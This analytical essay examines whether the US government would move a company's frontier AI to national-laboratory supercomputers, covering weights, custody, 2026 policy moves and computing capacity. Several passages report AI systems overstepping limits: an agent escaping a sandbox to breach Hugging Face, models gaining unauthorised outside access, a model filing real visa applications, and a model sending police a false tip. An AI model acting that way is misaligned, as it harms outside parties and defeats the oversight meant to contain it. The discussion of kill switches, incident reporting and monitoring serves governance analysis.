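# Whether governments would move a private company's powerful AI to state supercomputers

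## What moving an AI to a state supercomputer means

Private companies build the most capable general AI models, called frontier models. Governments have their own supercomputers. The best-known American ones are at the Energy Department's national laboratories, where scientists use them to simulate nuclear weapons, materials and the climate. If a company built a model that officials came to consider decisive, perhaps because it found flaws in an enemy's networks faster than any human team could, would the government move it to a state supercomputer?

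"Move" could mean several things. Officials might only want to use the model, or they might want a copy on computers they control. They might also care very little where it runs and a great deal about who decides its uses. Public debate tends to call all of this "nationalisation", which strictly means taking a company or its assets into state ownership. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* argues that the word obscures the more precise questions of who has custody of a model, who may release it, who gets access to it and who has the final say. These questions can have different answers, and seizing a company is only the most extreme option.

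### Weights, training and inference

A modern AI model is a neural network, made up of layers of simple processing nodes. Each connection between nodes has a strength, represented by a number called a weight. During training, a computer runs the model on enormous quantities of text, images or other data, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes, so no programmer writes them. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the first and most computationally intensive stage, pre-training, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. A second stage, post-training, adapts the resulting base model to particular uses. It takes less computing but much more human labour.

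Inference happens after training, when someone gives the finished model a question or task and a computer runs the model's weights to produce an answer.

Making a model's weights costs far more than using them. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who obtains finished weights avoids that expense. According to RAND, they then need only the model's architecture (the layout of its layers and connections), which they might be able to infer from the weights, and enough computing to run the model. RAND put the cost of running it at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). These are 2024 prices for 2024 models. Newer "reasoning" models use more computing per question because they work through long intermediate steps before they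 answer, and a whole department of heavy users could still need a very large machine.

If a government seizes a steel mill, the owner loses the mill, but a model's weights are a file that can be copied while the original goes on serving customers. RAND put the largest models of 2024 at terabytes of storage, and two terabytes would cross a link of ten gigabits a second in just under half an hour. A company can therefore give the state a model without losing any production. For the same reason, having its own copy does not help a government stop other people from using the model.

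The weights file also lacks the software that companies add around a model, such as filters that block harmful requests and tools that let it act on a computer. A laboratory that received only the weights would have to obtain or build this software too. The larger omission is know-how. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) contrasts weights, which an organisation can isolate as a single digital object, with the methods behind them, which are scattered across code, documents, conversations and researchers' memories. Someone with the weights could work out some of these methods, but not all.

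Training methods improve quickly. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed for language models to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that pace, a developer with current methods could match a two-year-old model with about an eighth of the computing. If a state held only a copy of a model, that model would fall steadily behind, and the state would not know how to train its successor.

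### Four outcomes

The mildest outcome is *access*, the right to use or test a model that stays on machines the company controls. Users normally reach such a model through an application programming interface (API), a software connection that carries requests to the model and returns its answers. The company can monitor their use, replace the model with a newer version or cut them off. Governments can still get quite a lot this way. For example, an order President Trump signed on 2 June 2026 asks developers to let the government examine certain models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them. The company keeps the weights throughout, and R&D World's *Why Washington wants a 30-day look at frontier AI before it ships* (2026) describes the framework as voluntary.

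With a *hosted copy*, the weights run on a state machine while the company keeps the original and still owns the model. OpenAI installed a model this way at Los Alamos National Laboratory. If the machine is on a classified network, which holds secret information and has no connection to the public internet, the company's engineers cannot monitor traffic remotely or update the model quickly, as they could through an API.

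A government could also offer its machines for *future training*. The company would train its next model on the state supercomputer, and no existing model would have to move. This demands far more than hosting a copy, because the state must supply enough chips for pre-training, without interruption for weeks or months, and the company must bring its researchers and methods. The contract would determine who owns the resulting weights. The state would have roughly the leverage of a landlord, since it could refuse to renew the agreement.

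The last outcome, *transfer of control*, is a change in who decides how a model is trained, used, changed and switched off, whether or not the model moves to another machine. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) examines an extreme version in which the US government brings the development of human-level AI into a single project under its direct control. She takes no position on how likely this is, but notes in a footnote that it might not require nationalising any company. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president direct private production for national defence, and a president might try to use it to steer scarce computing power to the government's project until nobody else could train a frontier model. The companies would still exist but would have few decisions left to make. Hastings-Woodhouse adds that lawyers and others dispute whether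 the Act could be used this way in practice.

The more extreme of these outcomes do not always include the milder ones, as a small invented case shows.

### A copy without control, and control without a copy

Suppose a company called Halden trains a model called Tern. Halden signs a contract with a national laboratory and installs a copy of Tern on the laboratory's supercomputer. The laboratory may use Tern for materials research, but it may not retrain the model or pass it to another agency, and it must delete the weights after eighteen months. Halden continues to sell Tern to whomever it likes and starts training Tern 2, which it does not offer to the laboratory. The government now has a full copy of Tern's weights on its own supercomputer, but it has no say in what Halden does next.

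Possessing the model would give the laboratory some power beyond the contract, since nobody at Halden could physically stop it from breaking the terms. But the laboratory would then control only one copy of one model, and Halden's other customers would notice no difference.

In a different arrangement, Tern stays in Halden's data centre and no agency holds a copy, but a new law requires an official's signature before Halden may take on a customer. The same official can order changes to the model or have it switched off. The government then makes the important decisions about Tern without having its weights.

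American events in 2026 were closer to this second arrangement than the first. According to Mondaq's *License To Model* (2026), the Commerce Department used its export-control powers in June to order the AI company Anthropic to block all foreign nationals from accessing its model Fable 5 within 90 minutes. Anthropic disabled access but transferred no weights. The following month, *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

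Sources disagree about how much control this amounts to. A White House official told CNBC that all cooperation was voluntary and that companies still decided when and how widely to release their models, according to reporter.gr's *Ο Τραμπ παίρνει στα χέρια του την «πύλη» της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, a Greek account of the CNBC story. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, describes the administration's framework as a de facto licensing system. He wrote in mid-October, when the government had still not published the framework, so outsiders could not check the official's description against the text. The 90-minute order is better evidence than either description, because a company free to refuse would hardly have shut off a new product within days of its launch. Still, it was one order about one model, and access returned after some weeks of negotiation. Writers such as those at the Cairo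 Review use "soft nationalisation" to describe this kind of gradual growth in state control through rules, contracts and security demands, without state ownership.

### Four conditions for a move

A government will put a company's model on its own machines, whether as a hosted copy or for future training, only if four things hold together:

1. The government wants something that access cannot give.
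2. Its machines are adequate, and are so in time.
3. The company agrees, or the government can compel it.
4. The government prefers a move to the alternatives.

If officials only want to test a model for dangerous abilities, access to it will usually be enough, so the first condition usually won't be met. It is more likely to be met when they want to run the model on secret data that may not leave a classified network, or when they fear that the supplier might switch the model off.

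The second condition has a different threshold for each kind of move. A machine that could easily run a finished model might be wholly inadequate for training the next one. Timing also matters because models become outdated, so a supercomputer that opens in three years will not help with a model that officials consider decisive today.

A company should agree more readily to the state hosting a copy of its AI than to anything else on the list, since it keeps its product and its customers. It does take on a risk, because thieves could also target the second copy. Training on state machines is a bigger concession, and if a company refused, the government would have to look for legal powers to compel it.

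The fourth condition is separate from the first because a government can have a real need that access fails to meet and still have a cheaper way to meet it than moving the AI. It might, for instance, rent a secure commercial data centre or sign a contract that bars the supplier from withdrawing the model during a conflict.

Because all four conditions must hold, someone who finds each of them fairly plausible should still be cautious about the conclusion. As an illustration, if each condition were 70 per cent likely given the ones before it, the chance of a move would be 0.7 to the fourth power, or about 24 per cent. A transfer of control that leaves the model in place does not need the second condition, so a government could still give the company orders even if state computers were too poor for the model to be moved.

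### Who acts in the United States

At least four groups in the US government would have a part in such a move, and they want different things. President Trump gave each of them tasks in June 2026, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). Its general rule is that agencies should adapt commercial or openly available models, but may customise or build their own where security or the mission makes a commercial product unsuitable.

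The Energy Department has the laboratories and their supercomputers. Under the memorandum, it must develop ways of applying AI to national security through the Genesis Mission, a programme begun in November 2025 that joins the laboratories' computers, federal data and AI models. Scientists whose data and simulations are already on those machines would clearly find it convenient to have a model there too, but they have much less reason to care who else uses it.

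Military officials also worry that a supplier could fail them in the middle of an operation. Trump's memorandum directs the security agencies to ensure that no company can block, disable or degrade an AI system on which missions depend, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. Plain access does not meet this requirement well, because whoever runs the servers can turn them off. A hosted copy on an isolated network would physically remove that power. But the memorandum accepts "contractual clauses or other means", so a well-drafted contract might satisfy it without a move. The memorandum also calls for the quick adoption of advanced models from several suppliers, which weakens the case for spending years installing any one company's model.

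Intelligence agencies share the military's concern and are even more concerned about secrecy, because an analyst's questions to a model can reveal what the agency knows. The memorandum gives four bodies 120 days to start exchanges of data and models across several closed networks: the director of national intelligence, the military, the Energy Department and the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects government networks. They must also help willing companies protect their most advanced technology. These tasks conflict somewhat, because an agency that puts models on more networks has more copies to guard.

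White House staff have influence over both the machines and the models. The president's science adviser and budget director lead the work on a plan for national-security computing, which should include new high-security AI facilities if Congress provides the money. Their concern with the models has largely been what companies release and to whom, and having a copy in a national laboratory would not help with that. In October, Trump put the head of the intelligence agencies in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force", according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). This could in time bring the White House's aims closer to those of the intelligence agencies, but the early signs are modest. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that six technology companies met members of the administration's AI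 task force on 3 December and agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. Under these measures, the companies continue to hold and run the models themselves.

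## What makes a government interested, and in what

Before moving a company's AI to its own supercomputers, a government would first have to want something that access to the AI cannot give. Writers made forecasts about what governments would want well before any AI was capable enough to test them, and several expected the state to take charge. Events in 2026 allow a partial test. AI agents broke into other organisations' computers, members of Congress drafted shutdown powers, and President Trump put the head of the intelligence agencies in charge of a task force. So far, officials have mostly asked companies for information and early access.

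### Forecasts of state control

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom observed that intelligence agencies did not seem to be looking very hard for promising AI projects, presumably because hardly anyone expected superintelligence (his term for AI far more capable than people) soon. If prestigious scientists came to believe it was close, he argued, the major agencies would probably start to monitor the people working on it. Any project that made enough progress "could then be promptly nationalized". Carrigan quotes the passage at length in *Nick Bostrom’s curiously exaggerated expectations of government regulation of AI*.

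Bostrom thought government monitoring was probable, but he wrote only that nationalisation could follow, and he mentioned regulation and bans as alternatives. He also worried that AI research would be hard to police in full, because it required only a personal computer. That worry doesn't apply to today's leading projects, since pre-training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of chips, and the companies that own that many are well known. Carrigan calls the passage politically naive, not least because Bostrom seems to assume that technology companies have no ties to the national security state. If Carrigan is right, a government has less to gain from nationalising a company than Bostrom supposed, because it already has some influence as a customer.

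Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked at an AI company, made a much bolder forecast in 2024. His argument, in Situational Awareness' *The Project*, goes roughly as follows:

1. Superintelligence would decide wars, and a lead of a few months could be enough.
2. Frightening demonstrations will convince officials of this. An AI might help a novice make a bioweapon, for example, or hack critical systems by itself.
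3. Private companies cannot protect such a system from Chinese spies, and officials will not leave a chief executive in sole command of it.
4. The government will therefore take charge in some form by 2027 or 2028.

Aschenbrenner imagined something like the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, or a joint venture in which the companies more or less voluntarily merged their efforts. He did not think the project had to involve literal nationalisation. A few hundred core researchers would move to a secure location, and the project would build an enormous new computing cluster at record speed. He was therefore predicting that future models would be trained under state control on a new cluster, not that a finished model would be moved to an existing national laboratory.

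The doubtful step is from the third premise to the conclusion, because a company could need the government's help against spies without needing the government to run it. Boeing and Lockheed Martin, Aschenbrenner's own examples, are private companies that keep military secrets under government rules. He answers that adequate security would eventually require extreme vetting, constant monitoring of researchers and physical protection of the data centres, which only the state could provide. Those measures would be intrusive, but a government that guards a data centre does not automatically decide what the company trains in it.

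His premises also imply that the US government would have gathered electrical engineers into a secret project, since electricity spread quickly, transformed the economy and became essential to every modern military. It never did, nor did it do so for steel or computing. Armed forces buy these things from private industry and keep only the last stages secret, such as the design of a particular bomber. Nuclear weapons are unusual because governments oversee so much of their production chain.

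Whether AI is more like electricity or the atomic bomb depends on how much work it takes to get a military result from a trained model. If a model is useful to an army only after officers have connected it to secret data and weapons, the army can protect those additions and buy the model as it buys electricity. If the model can do great damage as soon as someone runs it, the government has a much stronger reason to restrict access to it. The bomb is the better comparison in one respect, because someone who steals a model's weights skips training, the most expensive step. A government therefore has good reason to care about a company's security, though it could act on that concern without owning the company.

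A more modest forecast is that governments would gain influence over AI companies without taking them over. Governments care a great deal about national security, which a very capable AI would plainly affect, and existing laws on exporting militarily useful technology are broad enough for officials to threaten a company that resists. Officials could begin by visiting the leading companies and asking for regular updates on their progress, then demand more as the technology improved. Few executives would want to fight the security agencies in court. The June order about Anthropic's Fable 5 fits this forecast well, since officials used existing export-control powers and the company complied.

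Timing is the main difficulty with expecting governments to take control this way. Officials must take the technology seriously before they use their powers, and by the time a demonstration convinces them, other companies and foreign states may have similar models. Governments have time to take control of the necessary chips if AI that can do many ordinary jobs arrives several years before AI that can do AI research, but they may have almost none if both arrive together.

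### Five interests

Forecasts like these tend to conflate at least five things a government might want: to use an AI, keep it from rivals, check that it is safe, share in its profits, and direct its development. Each calls for a different arrangement, and some do not involve state supercomputers.

A government that wants to *use* a model usually needs only access, though it may prefer to host its own copy if it needs secrecy or distrusts the supplier.

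Hosting a copy of the model on a state supercomputer does nothing to keep it from rivals. For that, the government would do better to improve the company's security, restrict whom it can sell to, and limit exports of the chips a rival could use to train a similar model. If officials take these measures far enough, they end up deciding who may use the model, which amounts to a transfer of control.

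To *check* a model's safety, officials need time with it before release, information about how the company trained it, and prompt reports when something goes wrong. They can get most of this through access to the model and documents from the company. A government-hosted copy would help in a few cases, for example if examiners wanted to compare the model's answers about weapons with classified designs.

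A government interested in *profits* would want taxes, royalties or shares. That interest could become strong without any frightening demonstration. In the comments on *Superintelligence 7* (KatjaGrace, 2014), a reading-group post about Bostrom's book, the AI researcher Paul Christiano wrote that governments or others were much more likely to confiscate an economically dominant firm's assets by force than the firm was to start stealing the world's resources. But a government that only wants money has little reason to move the model, since the company earns that money by serving customers from its own data centres.

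*Directing* development means deciding what the next model will learn to do, how quickly the company builds it and when the work stops. A copy of the current model is almost useless for this, so the government needs either authority over the company or control of the machines on which the company trains future models. Aschenbrenner's forecast depends on this interest more than on any other.

So a government has little reason to want a company's AI on its own machines unless it wants to use or direct that AI. Wanting to use it is a reason mainly when the work is secret or critical, and wanting to direct it is a reason to move the next model rather than the present one.

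### What officials asked for after each event

Trump's order of 2 June, which set up a voluntary 30-day look at new models, was aimed mainly at checking them. The White House's fact sheet on the order, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), argued that growing AI capabilities raised new cyber and national security concerns, and that government should work with innovators rather than stifle them. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that the order explicitly says its framework authorises no compulsory licences, permits or clearance before release. The Fable 5 order, later the same month, was far more forceful and was aimed at denial.

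An event in July came closer to the demonstration Aschenbrenner had described. An OpenAI agent, an AI system that takes actions on a computer by itself, broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the agent had escaped from a sandbox, an isolated environment for testing software. Anthropic then warned that its own models had also broken out of tests and gained unauthorised access to outside organisations.

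The breach was less alarming than an attack on a power grid would have been, and OpenAI said its evaluation had prompted the models to pursue advanced exploitation. The breach still weakens the comparison between AI and electricity. A power station is not itself a weapon, but the agent carried out a real intrusion without anyone first building a secret military system around it.

Two days after OpenAI disclosed the breach, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, responded by introducing the AI Kill Switch Act. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill would have the Homeland Security Department require companies to keep the ability to stop or shut down their most powerful systems. Companies would have 15 days to report certain incidents, after which the department could order a slowdown or shutdown.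 Defying an emergency order could cost $20 million a day. The bill applies to systems that cost over $100 million in computing to train. An operator that offers such a system to others is covered only if it also earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous year.

A power to stop a system is a narrow form of direction, and it requires no copy of the model. The bill might not have covered the Hugging Face breach that prompted it, because it excludes incidents during structured testing and systems that a company has not offered to others. The breach began during a test of a model OpenAI had not released.

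Other members want to make safety checks compulsory. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November. Developers would have to give the NSA access to certain models before release, and information about their training and safety tests. The agency would have 30 days, and possibly 30 more, to look for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons. Companies would generally have to carry out its recommendations before deployment, but could proceed if the government missed its deadline. MeriTalk describes the NSA as getting access to the models, so an intelligence agency could gain considerable power over releases without holding the weights. Both bills were still in committee in November.

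In October, Anthropic disclosed a set of incidents that Hoefer (2026) describes in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*. A model had been told to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and used that instead. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications between May and August, none of which the department processed. According to MeriTalk (2026), Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said officials immediately told Anthropic to help the affected organisations, patch their systems and prevent a repeat. He also cited the case as a reason to consider making incident reports compulsory.

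Reports may not be enough. In another of these incidents, an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Hoefer notes that the company detected this in late September and that the police heard about it in early October. Most of the delay came before Anthropic knew about the tip, so a duty to report at once would have shortened it only slightly. To get faster warnings, officials would need the company to monitor its models better, or would need a way to monitor them themselves. That could lead to much deeper access than a 30-day test before release, but it would be access to the company's systems, because officials could not use a copy on a government machine to see what the original was doing elsewhere.

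### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October. His administration now uses "super intelligence" as its official term for AI in general, so the name does not imply that officials think anyone has built superintelligence in Bostrom's sense.

Clayton is the chair. His vice-chairs are Andrew Ferguson, head of the Federal Trade Commission, a consumer-protection and competition regulator; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering; and Scott Kupor, head of the government's personnel office. The Hindustan Times also lists Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth as members, and Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks and former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice as outside participants. Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, adds Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.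 None of these people comes from the Energy Department. The press lists may be incomplete, but a body created mainly to put models on the national laboratories' machines would probably include someone from the department that oversees them.

The force adopted its charter at its first official meeting on 15 October. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that this began a 120-day period, ending on 12 February 2027, for settling how the government should handle AI. The Hindustan Times reports that the force must advise Trump on AI risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible consequences of excessive regulation. It will also study threats to finance, energy, transport, farming and water supplies, and consider whether the law should require AI companies to notify the government of breaches and attempts to bypass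 safeguards.

CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews* reports that the first meeting set up three committees, with Michael in charge of incident reports and responses, Kupor of critical infrastructure, and Ferguson of law enforcement and company responsibility. Clayton said the FTC or the Justice Department would deal with any wrongdoing. The task force also commissioned a study from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity, biological threats and "model control and accountability". That last phrase is vague enough to include state control, but NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks* says the White House's account of the meeting mentioned no discussion of new laws or rules.

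The force's leaders have been blunter in public, warning companies that same week that they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility," as Stan reports. Kupor told CNBC that officials would not just wait for companies to report that they had done their work. He suggested that independent auditors could report to company boards, with the government still able to verify the results, according to MeriTalk. This goes beyond self-reporting, but its purpose is still to check the models.

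Other parts of the government have put some of this into practice. On 16 October the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published voluntary guidance on incidents during the training and testing of AI agents. Hoefer explains that its central term, "control incident", covers significant actions by an agent that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits its operator set, even if no one outside the company is harmed. Companies can also report near misses, which are a separate category. The guidance calls on companies to keep tamper-resistant logs, investigate root causes and strengthen controls before they restart a system.

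The Justice Department announced its own task force on 5 November. Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) summarises its aims as coordinating investigations and lawsuits involving AI and preventing misuse by foreign states and criminals. The task force is also the department's main contact with Clayton's group. Combining these roles is awkward because a frank incident report would help a prosecutor establish what a company knew and when. Companies might therefore write more guarded reports, which would strengthen the case for officials to look at the systems directly. CNA reports that the companies that met the administration on 3 December agreed to aim for independent board committees to review their compliance with the White House accord by the end of January.

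None of this looks much like a government preparing to build AI. Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* says the force will not function as a research laboratory, and quotes Clayton as saying "the risk of not being first is high". Kupor has argued against a broad slowdown, saying America's adversaries would carry on regardless. Officials who hold these views want the companies to move quickly, and taking over a company would be a risky way to achieve that.

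Aschenbrenner could reply that he expected the government to be late and clumsy. After Albert Einstein wrote to the president about atomic bombs in 1939, an official committee on uranium achieved very little. It gave the physicist Enrico Fermi only $6,000 for his research, after months of waiting, and a full-scale effort began only in December 1941. A task force that commissions studies in late 2026 is compatible with a state project in 2028, but so is almost any feeble early response. The resemblance is therefore poor evidence that a project is coming. His dates are a better test, because the forecast will have failed if no core research team has moved to a secure site under government direction by the end of 2028.

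He also thought that the discovery of Chinese spies inside the leading AI companies was fairly likely to be a major part of the trigger. A case in the autumn was somewhat similar. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) recounts a *New York Times* report that US intelligence officials had concluded that a former executive of Megaspeed, a major customer of the chipmaker Nvidia, was a Chinese intelligence asset with a close relationship to Nvidia's chief executive. Members of both parties in Congress pushed for investigations and stricter chip export controls. Nvidia makes chips rather than frontier models, so a theft of model weights might well provoke a stronger reaction. In this case, though, the scandal increased demand for denying China chips, which Congress could act on without a state AI project.

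### Signs that distinguish the interests

Officials can describe almost any policy as necessary for national security, so their spending and orders are better evidence of what they want. The table lists signs that would point to each interest.

| Interest | Budgets | Clearances | Orders | Staffing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Using the model | Chips and secure networks for inference | Engineers who install and maintain it | Suppliers must not cut off service | Operators and analysts |
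| Denying it to rivals | Site security and export enforcement | Company staff who can reach the weights | Limits on customers and chip sales | Counter-intelligence officers |
| Checking its safety | Test laboratories | Outside examiners | Early access and incident reports | Evaluators and auditors |
| Sharing its profits | Share purchases | None | Taxes or royalties | Finance and tax officials |
| Directing its development | Large training clusters, funded for years | Researchers designing the next model | Instructions on what to train and when to stop | AI researchers on the state's payroll |

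Most of the signs from late 2026 point to an interest in checking and denial. Ferguson's and Kupor's committees deal with company conduct and the protection of infrastructure, and Michael's main task is to set up a warning system. The Justice Department's task force includes the FBI and the department's national security division, which is consistent with an interest in foreign misuse. Clayton has also taken charge of the White House cyber office until the Senate confirms a permanent head, according to an Axios story relayed by the Russian newspaper Vedomosti in November. That gives an intelligence chief more influence over AI policy, but the sign is ambiguous because intelligence agencies have reasons to use, guard and test models. Bessent's place on the force is also ambiguous. A treasury secretary might be there to claim a share of AI profits, or because the force is studying risks to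 the financial system.

Security clearances would be more informative if one knew who was receiving them. According to MeriTalk, Gottheimer has argued that outside testing organisations lack the clearances to replace government reviews, so clearing more of their staff would suggest that the government wants to check models. Clearing a few engineers to maintain a model on a classified network would suggest that it wants to use one. Vetting a frontier company's whole research staff and moving them into secure buildings would be much closer to what Aschenbrenner predicted.

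Budgets are probably the hardest sign of a government's interest to fake. Senate appropriators have sought more money and staffing protections for CISA, but that agency helps defend civilian networks and has no obvious need for a frontier model's weights. It would be more relevant if Congress funded the high-security AI facilities in Trump's June memorandum. A facility just large enough to run finished models would suggest that the government wanted to use them. If it had enough chips for months of pre-training, that would be the clearest available evidence that the government wanted to direct development.

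The new Congress will have a large say in this. Democrats won majorities in both houses in November, and Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) predicts that they will press for laws on data centres, model safety, cybersecurity, workers' welfare, civil rights and national security. Members of both parties have shown interest in proposals ranging from mandatory kill switches to a ban on superintelligence. A ban would be the strongest form of government control over development, but it would leave no new model to move to state supercomputers.

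## Whether state machines could run or train the model

The US Energy Department has the second, third and fourth fastest supercomputers in the world, according to the Top500, the best-known ranking. The government could probably run a company's AI on machines like these, but training a better one is much harder. The ranking is a poor guide to either task because it measures a kind of arithmetic that AI hardly uses.

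### Why the rankings mislead

The Top500 ranks computers by their scores on LINPACK, a benchmark that measures how quickly they solve a huge set of linear equations. China's LineShine leads the November 2026 list at 2.198 exaflops, and El Capitan, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, is second at 1.809, according to The Vanguard USA's *ORNL's Lux Supercomputer Debuts at No. 14 on the Top500* (2026). One exaflop is a billion billion arithmetic operations a second.

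LINPACK works with 64-bit numbers, which are accurate to about 16 digits. Physicists who simulate a nuclear explosion need that accuracy, since small rounding errors can build up over millions of steps. A neural network usually works about as well with its weights rounded to 16 or 8 bits, and sometimes even 4, and a chip designed for these less precise numbers can multiply far more of them each second.

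A machine's speeds at high and low precision used to be correlated. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) explain in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* that this changed once chipmakers added special circuits for AI. For example, Japan's Fugaku and Microsoft's Eagle have similar LINPACK scores, but Eagle is almost seven times as fast at 8-bit arithmetic because Fugaku has no AI chips.

Lux, which Oak Ridge National Laboratory opened to scientists in November 2026, has the same gap within one machine. It ranked only 14th on the Top500. TechRadar's *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer* (2026) gives Lux's theoretical peak as 0.317 exaflops at 64 bits and 20 exaflops at 8 bits, 63 times as much.

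AI also needs a lot of memory on each chip and fast links between chips, and LINPACK is a weak test of both. A chip works quickly only on weights in its own fast memory, so a machine that is short of memory will run a large model badly however fast it calculates. A frontier model is too big for one chip, so dozens of chips share it and exchange partial results for every token they produce. During training, thousands of chips must also repeatedly synchronize new values for the weights, and slow links leave expensive chips idle. Government supercomputers have fairly good links because large simulations need them too.

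The list also omits many of the biggest AI machines, because entry is voluntary. Pilz and colleagues point out that cloud companies have little reason to interrupt paying work for a benchmark or to show competitors what they own. Eagle is the only machine from a large American technology company in the top ten printed in Tom's Hardware's *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers* (2026). The Energy Department's machines rank high partly because many large AI machines were not entered.

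### Public and private shares of AI computing

Pilz and colleagues built their own dataset to get around these problems. They searched the web systematically for AI supercomputers, added suitable machines from the Top500 and other lists, and checked the candidates by hand. A machine counted if it had chips suitable for training AI and at least 1 per cent of the performance of the leading AI supercomputer of its day. They then calculated each machine's theoretical speed from the number and type of its chips.

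Companies' share of the total, measured by 16-bit speed, rose from less than 40 per cent in 2019 to about 80 per cent in early 2025, while the share of governments and universities fell from about 60 per cent to about 15 per cent. Machines with mixed ownership made up the rest.

These percentages are rough because the dataset covers only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. They probably overstate the public share, because governments tend to publish details of their machines and companies often do not. The true public share in 2025 was therefore probably below 15 per cent.

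It has probably fallen since. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation where several of the dataset's authors work, the total computing power of public machines grew by a factor of 1.8 a year between 2019 and 2025, while that of private machines grew by a factor of 2.7. At those rates, the ratio of public to private computing power falls by a third every year.

Epoch AI, counting chips by owner, found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 per cent of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. That leaves at most 29 per cent for all other companies, including xAI and the Chinese ones, and for every government and university in the world. These figures do not continue the earlier series, because they cover five companies and give no public share.

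### The largest machines

Companies seldom disclose how many chips a site has, so analysts often compare sites by electrical power. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) uses permits, company statements and satellite images of cooling equipment to estimate the power available to computing hardware. About 80 per cent of its estimates should be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. The table compares the three largest sites with the Energy Department's main machines. An H100 is an Nvidia chip that analysts use as a unit of AI computing.

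| Machine | Owner or operator | Size | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle | Amazon, for Anthropic | 1,037 MW | Operating; 1,925 MW planned by 2028 |
| Colossus 2 | xAI | 946 MW | Operating; 1,531 MW planned by 2027 |
| Stargate Abilene | Oracle, for OpenAI | 824 MW | Operating |
| El Capitan | Lawrence Livermore | AI speed of about 44,000 H100s | Operating |
| Venado | Los Alamos | 2,560 Nvidia Grace Hopper chips | Operating |
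| Lux | Oak Ridge, with AMD | Over 4,000 AMD MI355X chips | Opened in November 2026 |
| Equinox | Argonne | 10,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips | Due in the first half of 2026; apparently late |
| Doudna | Lawrence Berkeley | Over 10 times the speed of the laboratory's current machine | Due in mid-2027 |
| Discovery | Oak Ridge | No chip count | Delivery due in 2028 |
| Solstice | Argonne | 100,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips | Announced, with no date |

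Pilz and colleagues found that El Capitan, the largest public AI supercomputer they knew of, had 22 per cent of the AI performance of xAI's first Colossus, a machine with 200,000 chips. El Capitan cost about $600 million, while Colossus's hardware cost an estimated $7 billion. Companies have since built much larger sites than Colossus.

The difference in power is just as large. Frontier, the Oak Ridge machine that was the world's leading AI supercomputer as recently as 2023, needs about 40 megawatts. New Carlisle has about 26 times that, more than enough to supply San Diego. Companies rarely use a whole site for one model, since most divide their chips between training, experiments and customers. But a single project given a tenth of New Carlisle's power would still have more than twice Frontier's.

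Equinox and Solstice are the state machines that would most change this picture. ITPro's *US Department of Energy's supercomputer shopping spree continues with Solstice and Equinox* (2025) gave a delivery date only for Equinox, the smaller of the two. Equinox seems to have missed that date, because in November 2026 Oak Ridge still described Lux as the first major addition to the Department of Energy's computing for the Genesis Mission.

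Solstice is further off. In July 2026, Argonne asked companies and universities how they might help build and use a supercomputing centre with 100,000 graphics processing units (GPUs, the usual chips for AI). *Argonne Seeks Industry Input on National AI Supercomputing Center* (Smith, 2026) reports that the laboratory expected to need at least $6 billion of private investment in the first 18 months. The centre has a different name but the same site, size and chip supplier as Solstice, so the laboratory was apparently still seeking funding for Solstice nine months after announcing it.

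A machine with 100,000 Blackwell chips would also need 200 to 240 megawatts of electricity, five or six times as much as Frontier. This estimate is based on Epoch AI's entries for planned sites, which imply 2 to 2.4 kilowatts per chip, including its share of the supporting equipment.

### Running a finished model

To run a model at a useful speed, a laboratory needs enough chips to hold all its weights in memory. Engineers often call the weights parameters. The number of chips for one copy is roughly:

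chips per copy = parameters × bytes per parameter × allowance for working memory ÷ memory per chip

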